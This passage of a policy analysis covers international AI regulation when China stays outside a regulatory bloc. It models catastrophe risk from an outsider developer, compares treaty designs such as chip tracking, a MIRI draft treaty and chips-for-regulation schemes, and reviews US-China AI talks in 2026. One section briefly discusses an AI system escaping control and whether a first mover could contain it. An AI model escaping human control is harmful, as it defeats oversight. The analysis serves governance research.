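If the outsider also accepted the rules, the probability would be about 10%. Full coverage would therefore lower the probability by 31 percentage points, and partial coverage lowers it by 24, roughly three quarters as much. The table shows how the results change with the outsider's risk.

| Outsider's risk | No regime | Bloc covered | Points removed | Share of what full coverage would remove |
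|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36% | 10% | 26 | 100% |
| 10% | 41% | 17% | 24 | 76% |
| 30% | 54% | 35% | 19 | 42% |
| 60% | 74% | 63% | 11 | 17% |

The four covered developers together have about an 8% chance of causing a catastrophe, so an outsider with a 10% chance is more dangerous than all four combined. Even if the four eliminated their risk, the total would fall only from 17% to 10%. Once an outsider's risk exceeds theirs, further effort is better spent on the outsider, although the original rules were still worth having.

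The calculation is simple because it assumes the outsider's 10% stays the same whatever the bloc does. On that assumption, the regime can't make things worse, however reckless the outsider is. The assumption is roughly right for reporting rules and quick tests, but less likely to be right for a long slowdown, which may change who gets to a dangerous capability first.

### When the rules help the outsider arrive first

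Suppose now that the first developer to build a very powerful AI safely can prevent anyone else from causing a catastrophe. Only the first arrival then matters. The bloc's risk is 10% if one of its developers arrives first without a regime, and *b* if one does so under the regime. The outsider's risk is *q*, and the regime raises its chance of arriving first to *p*. The total risk under the regime is

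(1 − *p*)*b* + *pq*

If *R* is the total risk without the regime, partial coverage stops helping when *p* reaches

(*R* − *b*) ÷ (*q* − *b*)

If the outsider has a 5% chance of arriving first without a regime, and its risk is 30%, then *R* is 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 30% = 11%. If the regime cuts the bloc's risk to 2%, the limit is (11 − 2) ÷ (30 − 2), or about 32%. The regime then does more good than harm as long as the outsider's chance of arriving first stays below that limit. The next table repeats the calculation for other outsiders and for a weaker regime.

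| Outsider's risk | Limit on *p* if the bloc's risk falls to 2% | Limit on *p* if the bloc's risk falls to 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | none |
| 30% | 32% | 14% |
| 60% | 18% | 9% |

If the outsider is no more dangerous than the bloc was without rules, the regime doesn't increase the risk of catastrophe, even if it guarantees the outsider's victory. The worst rules slow the bloc a lot and make it only slightly safer. Light testing rules may reduce risk only a little, but they hardly change *p* because they shorten the lead by only days. A halt that outlasted the lead would raise *p* towards 100%, far above every numerical limit in the table.

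These limits concern only catastrophe, but a government in the bloc would also object to a safe Chinese victory. *Racing to the Precipice* models this objection as enmity. If a safe Chinese victory is half as bad as a catastrophe, the outsider with a 10% risk, which previously had no limit, has a limit of 19% under the stronger regime and 9% under the weaker one. So two people who agree on every probability can disagree about the regime if one fears Chinese dominance more.

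How a rule affects the outsider also depends on when it slows the bloc. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan simulates a leader and a follower. The follower starts six months behind, keeps racing, and gains safety knowledge at half the leader's full-speed rate. As in the calculation above, the first country to finish ends the danger for both.

| Rule for the leader | Chance of catastrophe worldwide |
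|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Ceiling on the risk it may run each month | 97% |
| AI research only with older models | 87% |
| 2.5% of compute for capability research | 57% |
| 5% for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% |
| 12-month pause while safety research continues | 29% |

The ceiling and the older-models rule backfire because they slow the leader mostly near the end, when capability is high and the less careful follower can catch up. Limits on compute spread the delay over the whole period. If there were no follower, the ceiling would lower the leader's risk from 75% to 65%, and the older-models rule would lower it to 68%.

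Lifland and colleagues want nearly the opposite timing. They criticise a constant limit on research compute because most of the delay it produces comes while models are still fairly weak. They would rather slow down late, when mistakes are more dangerous and better models can help with safety research. That makes sense for a developer with no close rival. They accept that delay at lower capability levels might be preferable if competitors can easily steal or distil the leader's models. Gan's percentages come from assumed inputs, including a 75% risk figure for an unregulated leader, which Lifland and colleagues offered only as an example. Gan's ranking is more informative than the numbers, and it suggests that partial coverage needs different rules from global coverage.

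### Fear of being overtaken

The bloc could abandon a working regime if its members believed that an outsider was about to overtake them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this fear can dominate a country's decision even if a catastrophe would hurt both sides equally. A country that expects its rival to go ahead anyway can't avoid the shared danger by waiting, so it considers only what it would lose by coming second. The argument is weaker if the country's restraint lowers the total risk, as it does in the example with five developers.

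Senator Cruz's call to outrace China appeals to the fear of falling behind, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, also cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. The argument was common enough in November 2025 for Scott Alexander to publish a rebuttal, even though that year's main bills would have shortened the American lead by only a few days. Evidently, people can fear falling behind even when a rule would give up little of the lead.

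The debate in the summer of 2026 gives more mixed evidence. On 4 June, Anthropic called on leading developers to slow down or pause. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), the company said that a pause by one developer would accomplish much less, and that developers in several countries would have to act under the same conditions. A White House order of 2 June had favoured voluntary partnerships over mandatory approval of new models. Fudan University, a Chinese institution judging American motives, interprets this as a wish to preserve American technological dominance.

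But David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected for a different reason. He accused Anthropic of using talk of risk to get rules that would protect it from cheaper open-source competitors. That objection would remain even if China joined the regime. By September, Amodei was willing for democracies to slow down before China agreed to anything, so fear of an outsider hasn't stopped everyone in the industry from supporting partial coverage.

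The same month, Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to safety controls and audits, but the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop new models. Gan's model of domestic racing implies that the accord won't slow the race, because each company gains as much as before from speeding up.

This evidence concerns whether governments and companies will adopt strict rules, since none has yet joined a binding international regime that it could leave. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change is a partial comparison. Barrett describes how the American refusal to ratify it influenced other countries. Australia also stayed out, and Canada hesitated before joining because the United States was its neighbour and largest trading partner. Many other countries still went ahead, so the absence of one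 large country weakened the agreement but did not destroy it.

Whether one departure leads to others depends on how many outsiders each member will tolerate. In a bloc of six countries, for example, the most nervous might leave if one major AI power is outside, the second if two are, and so on, up to the sixth if six are. With China outside, the first country leaves, which makes two outsiders and causes the second to leave, until nobody remains. If the most nervous member would instead tolerate one outsider, nobody leaves. A small change in one government's confidence can therefore decide whether the regime survives, even if the outsider's capabilities haven't changed.

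Disagreement about the size of the lead makes such a change more likely. In July, one index put Kimi K3 about six weeks behind the best American models, and another put it about five months behind. A government that had promised to resume full speed once the lead fell below three months would have quit under the first index but not the second. Lifland and colleagues' proposal to relax the limits if China accelerates has the same weakness. It would reassure members at the start but also give anyone who wanted to end the rules a reason to exaggerate Chinese progress. The bloc could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on one set of private tests.

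### Why an outsider might do less damage

Defenders of partial coverage point out that the bloc's developers are closer to building dangerous systems. If the first system that could escape control is likely to be American, rules for American companies address the most urgent danger. In Gan's example, an unregulated leader alone has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, and adding a racing follower raises the total only to 80%. Most of the initial risk therefore comes from a developer the bloc can regulate.

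This answer holds only until the outsider reaches the same capability. The bloc gains something lasting if it uses the months before then to learn how to control such systems, but if it only postpones its own training runs, the danger arrives a little later and from a different country. The answer also does little to address misuse if an open-weight model can be dangerous well below the frontier.

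Safety methods might also spread to developers that have not joined the regime. Lifland and colleagues propose that developers spend a minimum share of their compute, perhaps 25%, on safety research and publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A Chinese developer could then use the bloc's methods without repeating the expensive research. If it is eight months behind, many of these methods will be ready before it needs them. In the example with five developers, methods that reduced the outsider's risk from 30% to 10% would lower the total risk under the regime from 35% to 17%.

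The outsider still has to be willing to use these methods. A monitoring technique that slows a model or uses many chips will appeal least to a developer that is behind and short of compute. Some published safety work also makes models more capable. Lifland and colleagues would therefore let companies withhold details such as a model's design, but withholding them can make the research harder to use. Publishing ordinary AI research creates a similar conflict. Gan finds that if American developers immediately published every result that makes models more capable, they would have no reason to race one another, but foreign rivals could read the results too.

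The bloc could also use stronger models to defend against a weaker outsider. Barrett uses the term "single best effort" for a benefit that one country can supply for everyone. For example, American researchers developed the polio vaccines, and the whole world uses them. Similarly, when a leading model is the first to find a software flaw, developers could distribute a fix worldwide.

Only one defender has to find a software flaw, but everyone who uses the software has to install the fix, and a hospital that hasn't done so remains exposed. Biological defences, where they exist, may take much longer to produce and distribute than software repairs. Stronger models also help only if defenders can use them. A regime that keeps a model from the public may have to give hospitals, power companies and foreign governments access to it, which creates more opportunities for theft.

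Containing a system that has escaped control is much harder than repairing software. Gan shows that the risk of catastrophe depends heavily on whether the first country to succeed can do this. With both countries pausing for 24 months, the chance of catastrophe is 7% if the first to finish then ends the danger for everyone, but 79% if the follower's AI remains dangerous until the follower finishes too.

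A defence of this kind also requires the bloc to stay ahead, which it can't do indefinitely under a permanent cap on training compute.

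## What it would take to bring Chinese compute under the regime

A bloc that can't stay ahead forever will eventually want rules that bind Chinese developers too. It could get them by agreement, with both countries accepting limits and inspecting each other, or it could try withholding chips until China adopts rules of its own. If Chinese chip output stays small, an agreement is easier to verify, because inspectors have fewer factories and chips to count. Withholding chips also hurts China more, because it can't replace them. It is much less clear whether small output makes Beijing more willing to accept limits.

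### A treaty led by the United States and China

MIRI's November 2025 draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, places the agreement under an Executive Council with two initial members, the United States and China. The council decides by consensus, and either member can veto decisions by the technical body that does the daily work. In an emergency, the technical body can change a training threshold by itself, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

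A developer planning a training run between the treaty's monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP and its cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit its code and data beforehand, and the code could use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. Models that existed before the treaty could keep running, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

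Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100e and bring it into a declared facility. It would then update its register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Owners of small clusters might have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely. Inspectors would monitor the chips with cameras and by measuring power use and network traffic, and would rerun declared work to check the declarations. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

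The treaty also covers new chips. Inspectors would follow them from the memory and processor factories, through packaging, to a declared data centre. A factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but any sale of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both council members. The council could also limit annual production, so that no country built up enough capacity to race ahead after leaving the treaty.

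Better algorithms would erode these limits, so the treaty also restricts research that makes general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train, along with research on better AI chips and on training across scattered sites. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal. Scher and colleagues think governments could monitor the restricted fields through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Scher has since catalogued 28 ways to verify compliance with limits on research.

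The treaty's terms would both help and hurt China. They would end the American advantage in training, since 290 H100e are enough to reach the cap in 100 days and China has far more than that. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the treaty's drawbacks. But the United States would keep many more chips for running models, and China's chip industry might never catch up, because the research restrictions cover advances in chip manufacturing and the United States could veto any Chinese purchase of ASML's best machines.

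Taiwan's chip factories add another difficulty, because Beijing claims the island as Chinese territory. Scher and colleagues point to nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

Scher and colleagues accept that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the limits later.

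### Chips in exchange for regulation

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement relies on the bloc's control of the chip supply. Members would sell large quantities of the best chips only to countries that an international agency had found to meet its standards for AI regulation. This restriction is modeled on a rule in the Non-Proliferation Treaty that allows exports of nuclear material only to countries that comply with international safeguards.

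The scheme would develop in four phases:

1. Each advanced chip gets an identity number, and sellers report every transfer to a registry.
2. Auditors make random checks, and the last recorded holder is responsible for a missing chip.
3. Manufacturers add security features. A chip could, for instance, reveal its rough location by how long it takes to answer a signal, or stop working unless an outside authority kept renewing its licence.
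4. Members withhold chips from countries that don't comply.

Belfield expects the agency to begin without China because of general hostility between China and the United States, Chinese objections to export controls and Western fears of espionage. Because China could still qualify later, Belfield rejects the charge that the scheme is more antagonistic than the existing controls, which offered no such route when the paper appeared in 2024. Washington now reviews sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, so it could already attach safety conditions.

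The registry would cover foreign chips much better than Chinese ones. Belfield says it could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. None of them makes or sells Huawei's chips. The security features have the same limitation, since they depend on chips being made in member countries. Huawei would have to agree to add them, and the US government would have to trust the Chinese design.

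Denying China foreign chips can therefore bring Chinese-made chips under the regime only indirectly, by making China want foreign chips enough to accept inspection in return. The inspectors would need access to the Chinese-made chips too. Otherwise a developer could test only the models it trains on Nvidia chips and train the dangerous ones on Huawei's.

### What inspectors could establish about Chinese-made chips

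An investigator looking for an Nvidia chip that disappeared into China can at least start from Nvidia's sales records, but the records for a Huawei chip belong to Huawei and its Chinese suppliers. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use Epoch AI's data to trace about 78% of the world's AI chips to a named company. They can assign another 1.12 million chips only to China as a whole.

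Inspectors could learn most about chips that China had declared. If they can visit a chip, measure its power use and have it switched off, it matters little who made it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests one method that should work for any brand. Inspectors would allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but only slow ones to the outside. The group could still send text to users, but it couldn't exchange data fast enough to take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips but no access to the code.

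More precise tools are further from being usable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) assesses 20 of them and finds that those most useful for a treaty are the least mature. A meter inside the chip that counts its operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. Software can already distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, but researchers haven't systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise what they are doing.

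To count new chips, inspectors would need access to Chinese factories. China's small output clearly helps here, because only a few plants can make the parts. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex.

Even inside a known factory, inspectors would have to count finished parts. If they knew only how much memory CXMT had started to make, CXMT could hide output by declaring that 25% of it worked when the true figure was 30%. Epoch AI forecasts 240,000 Huawei chips with Chinese HBM in 2026, which would require 960,000 working stacks. If CXMT declared that many, the false yield would hide another 192,000, enough for 48,000 chips or about 24,000 H100e. These could perform 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. At a yield of 70%, the same five-point error would hide only about a third as much, so China's low yields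 make it less reliable to estimate output from declared yields.

Inspectors also couldn't rely on HBM to identify AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest large amounts of HBM as one way to recognise them, along with specialised circuits for multiplication. But half the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 use slower memory, so inspectors would have to examine the processors.

For each size of hidden cluster, the table shows what would be visible, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and the training run the cluster could complete in 100 days at 40% utilisation.

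| Hidden cluster | Visible signs if nobody disguises it | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | Very large site and power supply | 3.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 10,000 H100e | Unusually large cooling equipment | 3.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 1,000 H100e | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel | 3.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 100 H100e | Fits in a 12-metre container | 3.4 × 10²³ |

An image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need. It missed all the smaller ones, though there were only four. If a government conceals its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can't rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

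Satellites could therefore give some assurance that China is complying with a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, which takes 29,000 H100e to exceed in 100 days, but almost none for MIRI's cap of 10²⁴. For the stricter cap, inspectors would need help from people inside China. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests checking the records of companies that supply other specialised data-centre equipment, and inspecting declared sites for hidden rooms. Scher and colleagues also propose interviewing technicians and protecting whistleblowers.

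The more chips China already has, the more accurate the count must be. China will have roughly 2 million H100e of domestically designed chips at the end of 2026 if ChinaTalk's figure for 2025 and Epoch AI's production forecast are both right. Inspectors would have to account for all but 1.5% of them to rule out a hidden cluster of 29,000 H100e, and all but one in 7,000 to rule out a cluster of 290. If the stock grew to 20 million, those margins would shrink to 0.15% and one in 70,000.

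The best argument for monitoring Chinese factories early is that each year of untracked production adds to the number of chips inspectors must find later. Once they track every new chip, they need to search only for those made before tracking began.

How the two governments would check each other's compliance remains largely unsolved, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze the question. At MIRI's threshold, each government would have to rely on the other's police to search thousands of ordinary buildings.

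### Whether scarcity makes Beijing more willing

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that export controls can simplify a deal by concentrating compute in fewer countries, so that fewer governments have to take part. It adds that the United States may not need a deal, at least in the short term, if strong chip controls and secure model weights preserve its lead. Small Chinese chip output therefore makes an agreement more practical but also gives the United States less reason to seek one.

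Belfield makes the main case that scarcity would lead countries to negotiate. A state that needs advanced chips to compete has a reason to accept safeguards in exchange for them. Beijing has asked Washington in trade talks to relax its restrictions on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is some evidence that China wants relief.

The value of an offer depends on how much computing power China can produce on its own. The next table compares two hypothetical offers, a fixed 1 million H100e a year and 4% of Nvidia's annual output. It uses the earlier production forecasts and assumes that Nvidia's output doubles between 2028 and 2030.

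| Year | Chinese output, H100e | Extra compute from 1 million H100e | Extra compute from 4% of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.1 million | 91% | 84% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | 1.5 million | 67% | 267% |
| 2030, optimistic, Huawei only | 12–18 million | 6–8% | 44–67% |

A fixed quota would lose most of its appeal to China by 2030 if Chinese production went well. An offer that grew with Nvidia's output would appeal most around 2028, when American production has risen much faster than Chinese production. It would also be riskier then, because it would more than triple the compute that China adds in a year. If the deal later collapsed, China would keep any chips it had bought.

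There are also signs that Beijing values independence from foreign chip suppliers more than access to their chips. It has hesitated to buy H200s even though Washington may now license them. A government that expects to be cut off again may prefer a worse domestic chip, and a safety condition would add another way for foreign supply to be cut off.

China would find it especially hard to accept a deal that made its inferiority permanent. Belfield expects critics to say that the Secure Chips Agreement, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, unfairly divides countries into those that may have a dangerous capability and those that may not. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for numerical limits and inventories, but it is also a warning about unequal terms. It allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five that Britain or the United States could have,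 and Japan renounced it in 1934. An equal cap on training would avoid this problem, but MIRI's proposed restrictions on chip research and equipment would not.

Denying China chips may also make its compute harder to monitor. Belfield accepts that withholding chips encourages smuggling, methods that use less compute, and domestic supply chains, but judged in 2024 that Chinese self-sufficiency was years if not decades away. Huawei's 2026 output is already enough for large training runs, however, so the bloc could become unable to monitor a dangerous amount of compute well before China is self-sufficient.

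Much of what outsiders know about Chinese output comes from foreign companies that sell China tools and memory. As Chinese suppliers replace these companies, outsiders lose that information. Huawei, for example, is already shipping HBM without naming its source. Ansari warns that chipmaking will stay concentrated enough to allow hardware controls only for a limited time, and that developing the controls may take about as long.

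The bloc's bargaining position is therefore probably strongest in the next few years. It is more likely to get China to accept testing or reporting in exchange for chips than to accept a permanent limit on its industry. Beijing would have to give up some secrecy under testing or reporting, but China could keep trying to catch up.

### What the two governments have done

Some of the pressure for an international arrangement has come from employees of AI companies. In July 2026, more than 1,100 of them asked the US government in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

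Beijing rejected Amodei's plan in September, but it agreed to talk to Washington about AI during President Xi's state visit to the United States that same month. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which describes the same commitments but uses President Trump's preferred name for AI, "Super Intelligence". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Two days later, China called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

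These responses suggest that Beijing objects more to a coalition that sets terms for China than to discussing safety. But Beijing gives up little by agreeing to a dialogue, so its agreement is weak evidence of whether it would accept inspectors.

The United States then set out what it wanted from the talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected them to include sharing test methods and a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

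Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American rule on remote access to chips took effect. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI. Washington's opposition is therefore an obstacle to a treaty like MIRI's, whatever Beijing decides. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) also thought the new chip restrictions would test the improvement in relations.

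Trump said the next day that he and Xi had agreed to work out joint AI safety measures (RIA Novosti, *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ*, 2026). Bessent described a more specific understanding, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). By the end of November, neither government had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). None of these announcements commits either country to count chips, limit training or admit inspectors.

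### Designs that ask less of Beijing

The bloc could start its own regime without China's cooperation and publish the terms on which China may join. To join, China would have to regulate its frontier developers and let inspectors confirm that those developers follow the rules. It might be able to build on a draft Chinese AI law, which Belfield notes also ties extra scrutiny to training compute.

The bloc could expand its offer in steps as China gave inspectors more access. It might begin by renting chips to Chinese developers that report their training runs, because it can end a rental if the developer breaks the terms. It could then sell chips with limited connections between them, which Belfield suggests for countries that can't buy the normal versions. These chips would help Chinese companies run models for users but would be poor for large training runs. The bloc would sell unrestricted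 chips last, after inspectors had access to Chinese-made clusters too.

Such an offer fails if Beijing doesn't believe it. Washington would have to state the conditions precisely and keep them separate from trade disputes. Otherwise, Chinese officials could reasonably expect new demands after meeting the first ones. Congress could make the promise more credible by writing the conditions into law, though they would then be harder to adjust as the technology changed.

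Another design would leave China out until it crosses a stated threshold, after which both sides would accept the same limits. Ansari mentions a related proposal for a conditional safety treaty with mutual verification. China would have to sign in advance and promise to give inspectors access once the limits began. Without that promise, it could cross the threshold and refuse to comply, leaving the bloc with only a warning.

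The line should be something both sides can observe:

- **A large cluster.** Satellites could probably detect a site of 100,000 H100e. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia already had about 81,000 in August, so China might cross this line soon. A developer could also avoid it by spreading chips over several smaller sites.
- **Domestic production.** The limits could start when China makes a million H100e a year from Chinese parts alone. Outsiders would have to take chips apart and estimate how many Huawei had sold, unless China opened its factories.
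- **Capability.** A Chinese model could trigger the limits by coming within three months of the best American model on agreed private tests. The test methods that Bessent wants to share would help, but Chinese developers could keep their strongest models for internal use.

Beijing may find a future limit easier to accept because it would not constrain China today. But the limit would take effect just as China was catching up, when giving up further progress would seem most unfair. Equal limits would help, as would requiring the bloc to stop its own larger training runs on the same day. American negotiators would find that requirement hard to accept because they would be agreeing in advance to stop using their larger supply of chips.

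Narrow agreements avoid most of these problems by dealing with one danger at a time. The incident channel is the furthest advanced. To make it useful, Beijing and Washington would both have to name an office that can answer at any hour, agree on which incidents to report, and be willing to admit an embarrassing failure quickly. Neither would have to reveal how many chips it has.

The two countries could also agree that developers must test whether their models help with biological weapons and cyberattacks before publishing the weights. Beijing would have to impose this rule on companies such as Moonshot, which have gained much of their influence by publishing models freely. It has its own reason to do so, because a pathogen or computer worm made with a Chinese model could harm China too.

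Foreign governments could check compliance without entering a Chinese data centre, because anyone can download an open-weight model and test it. The British and American testing bodies assessed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3 about a week after its release. A test after release comes too late to recall a dangerous model, but it would show whether the developer had tested the model honestly, in time for the next release.
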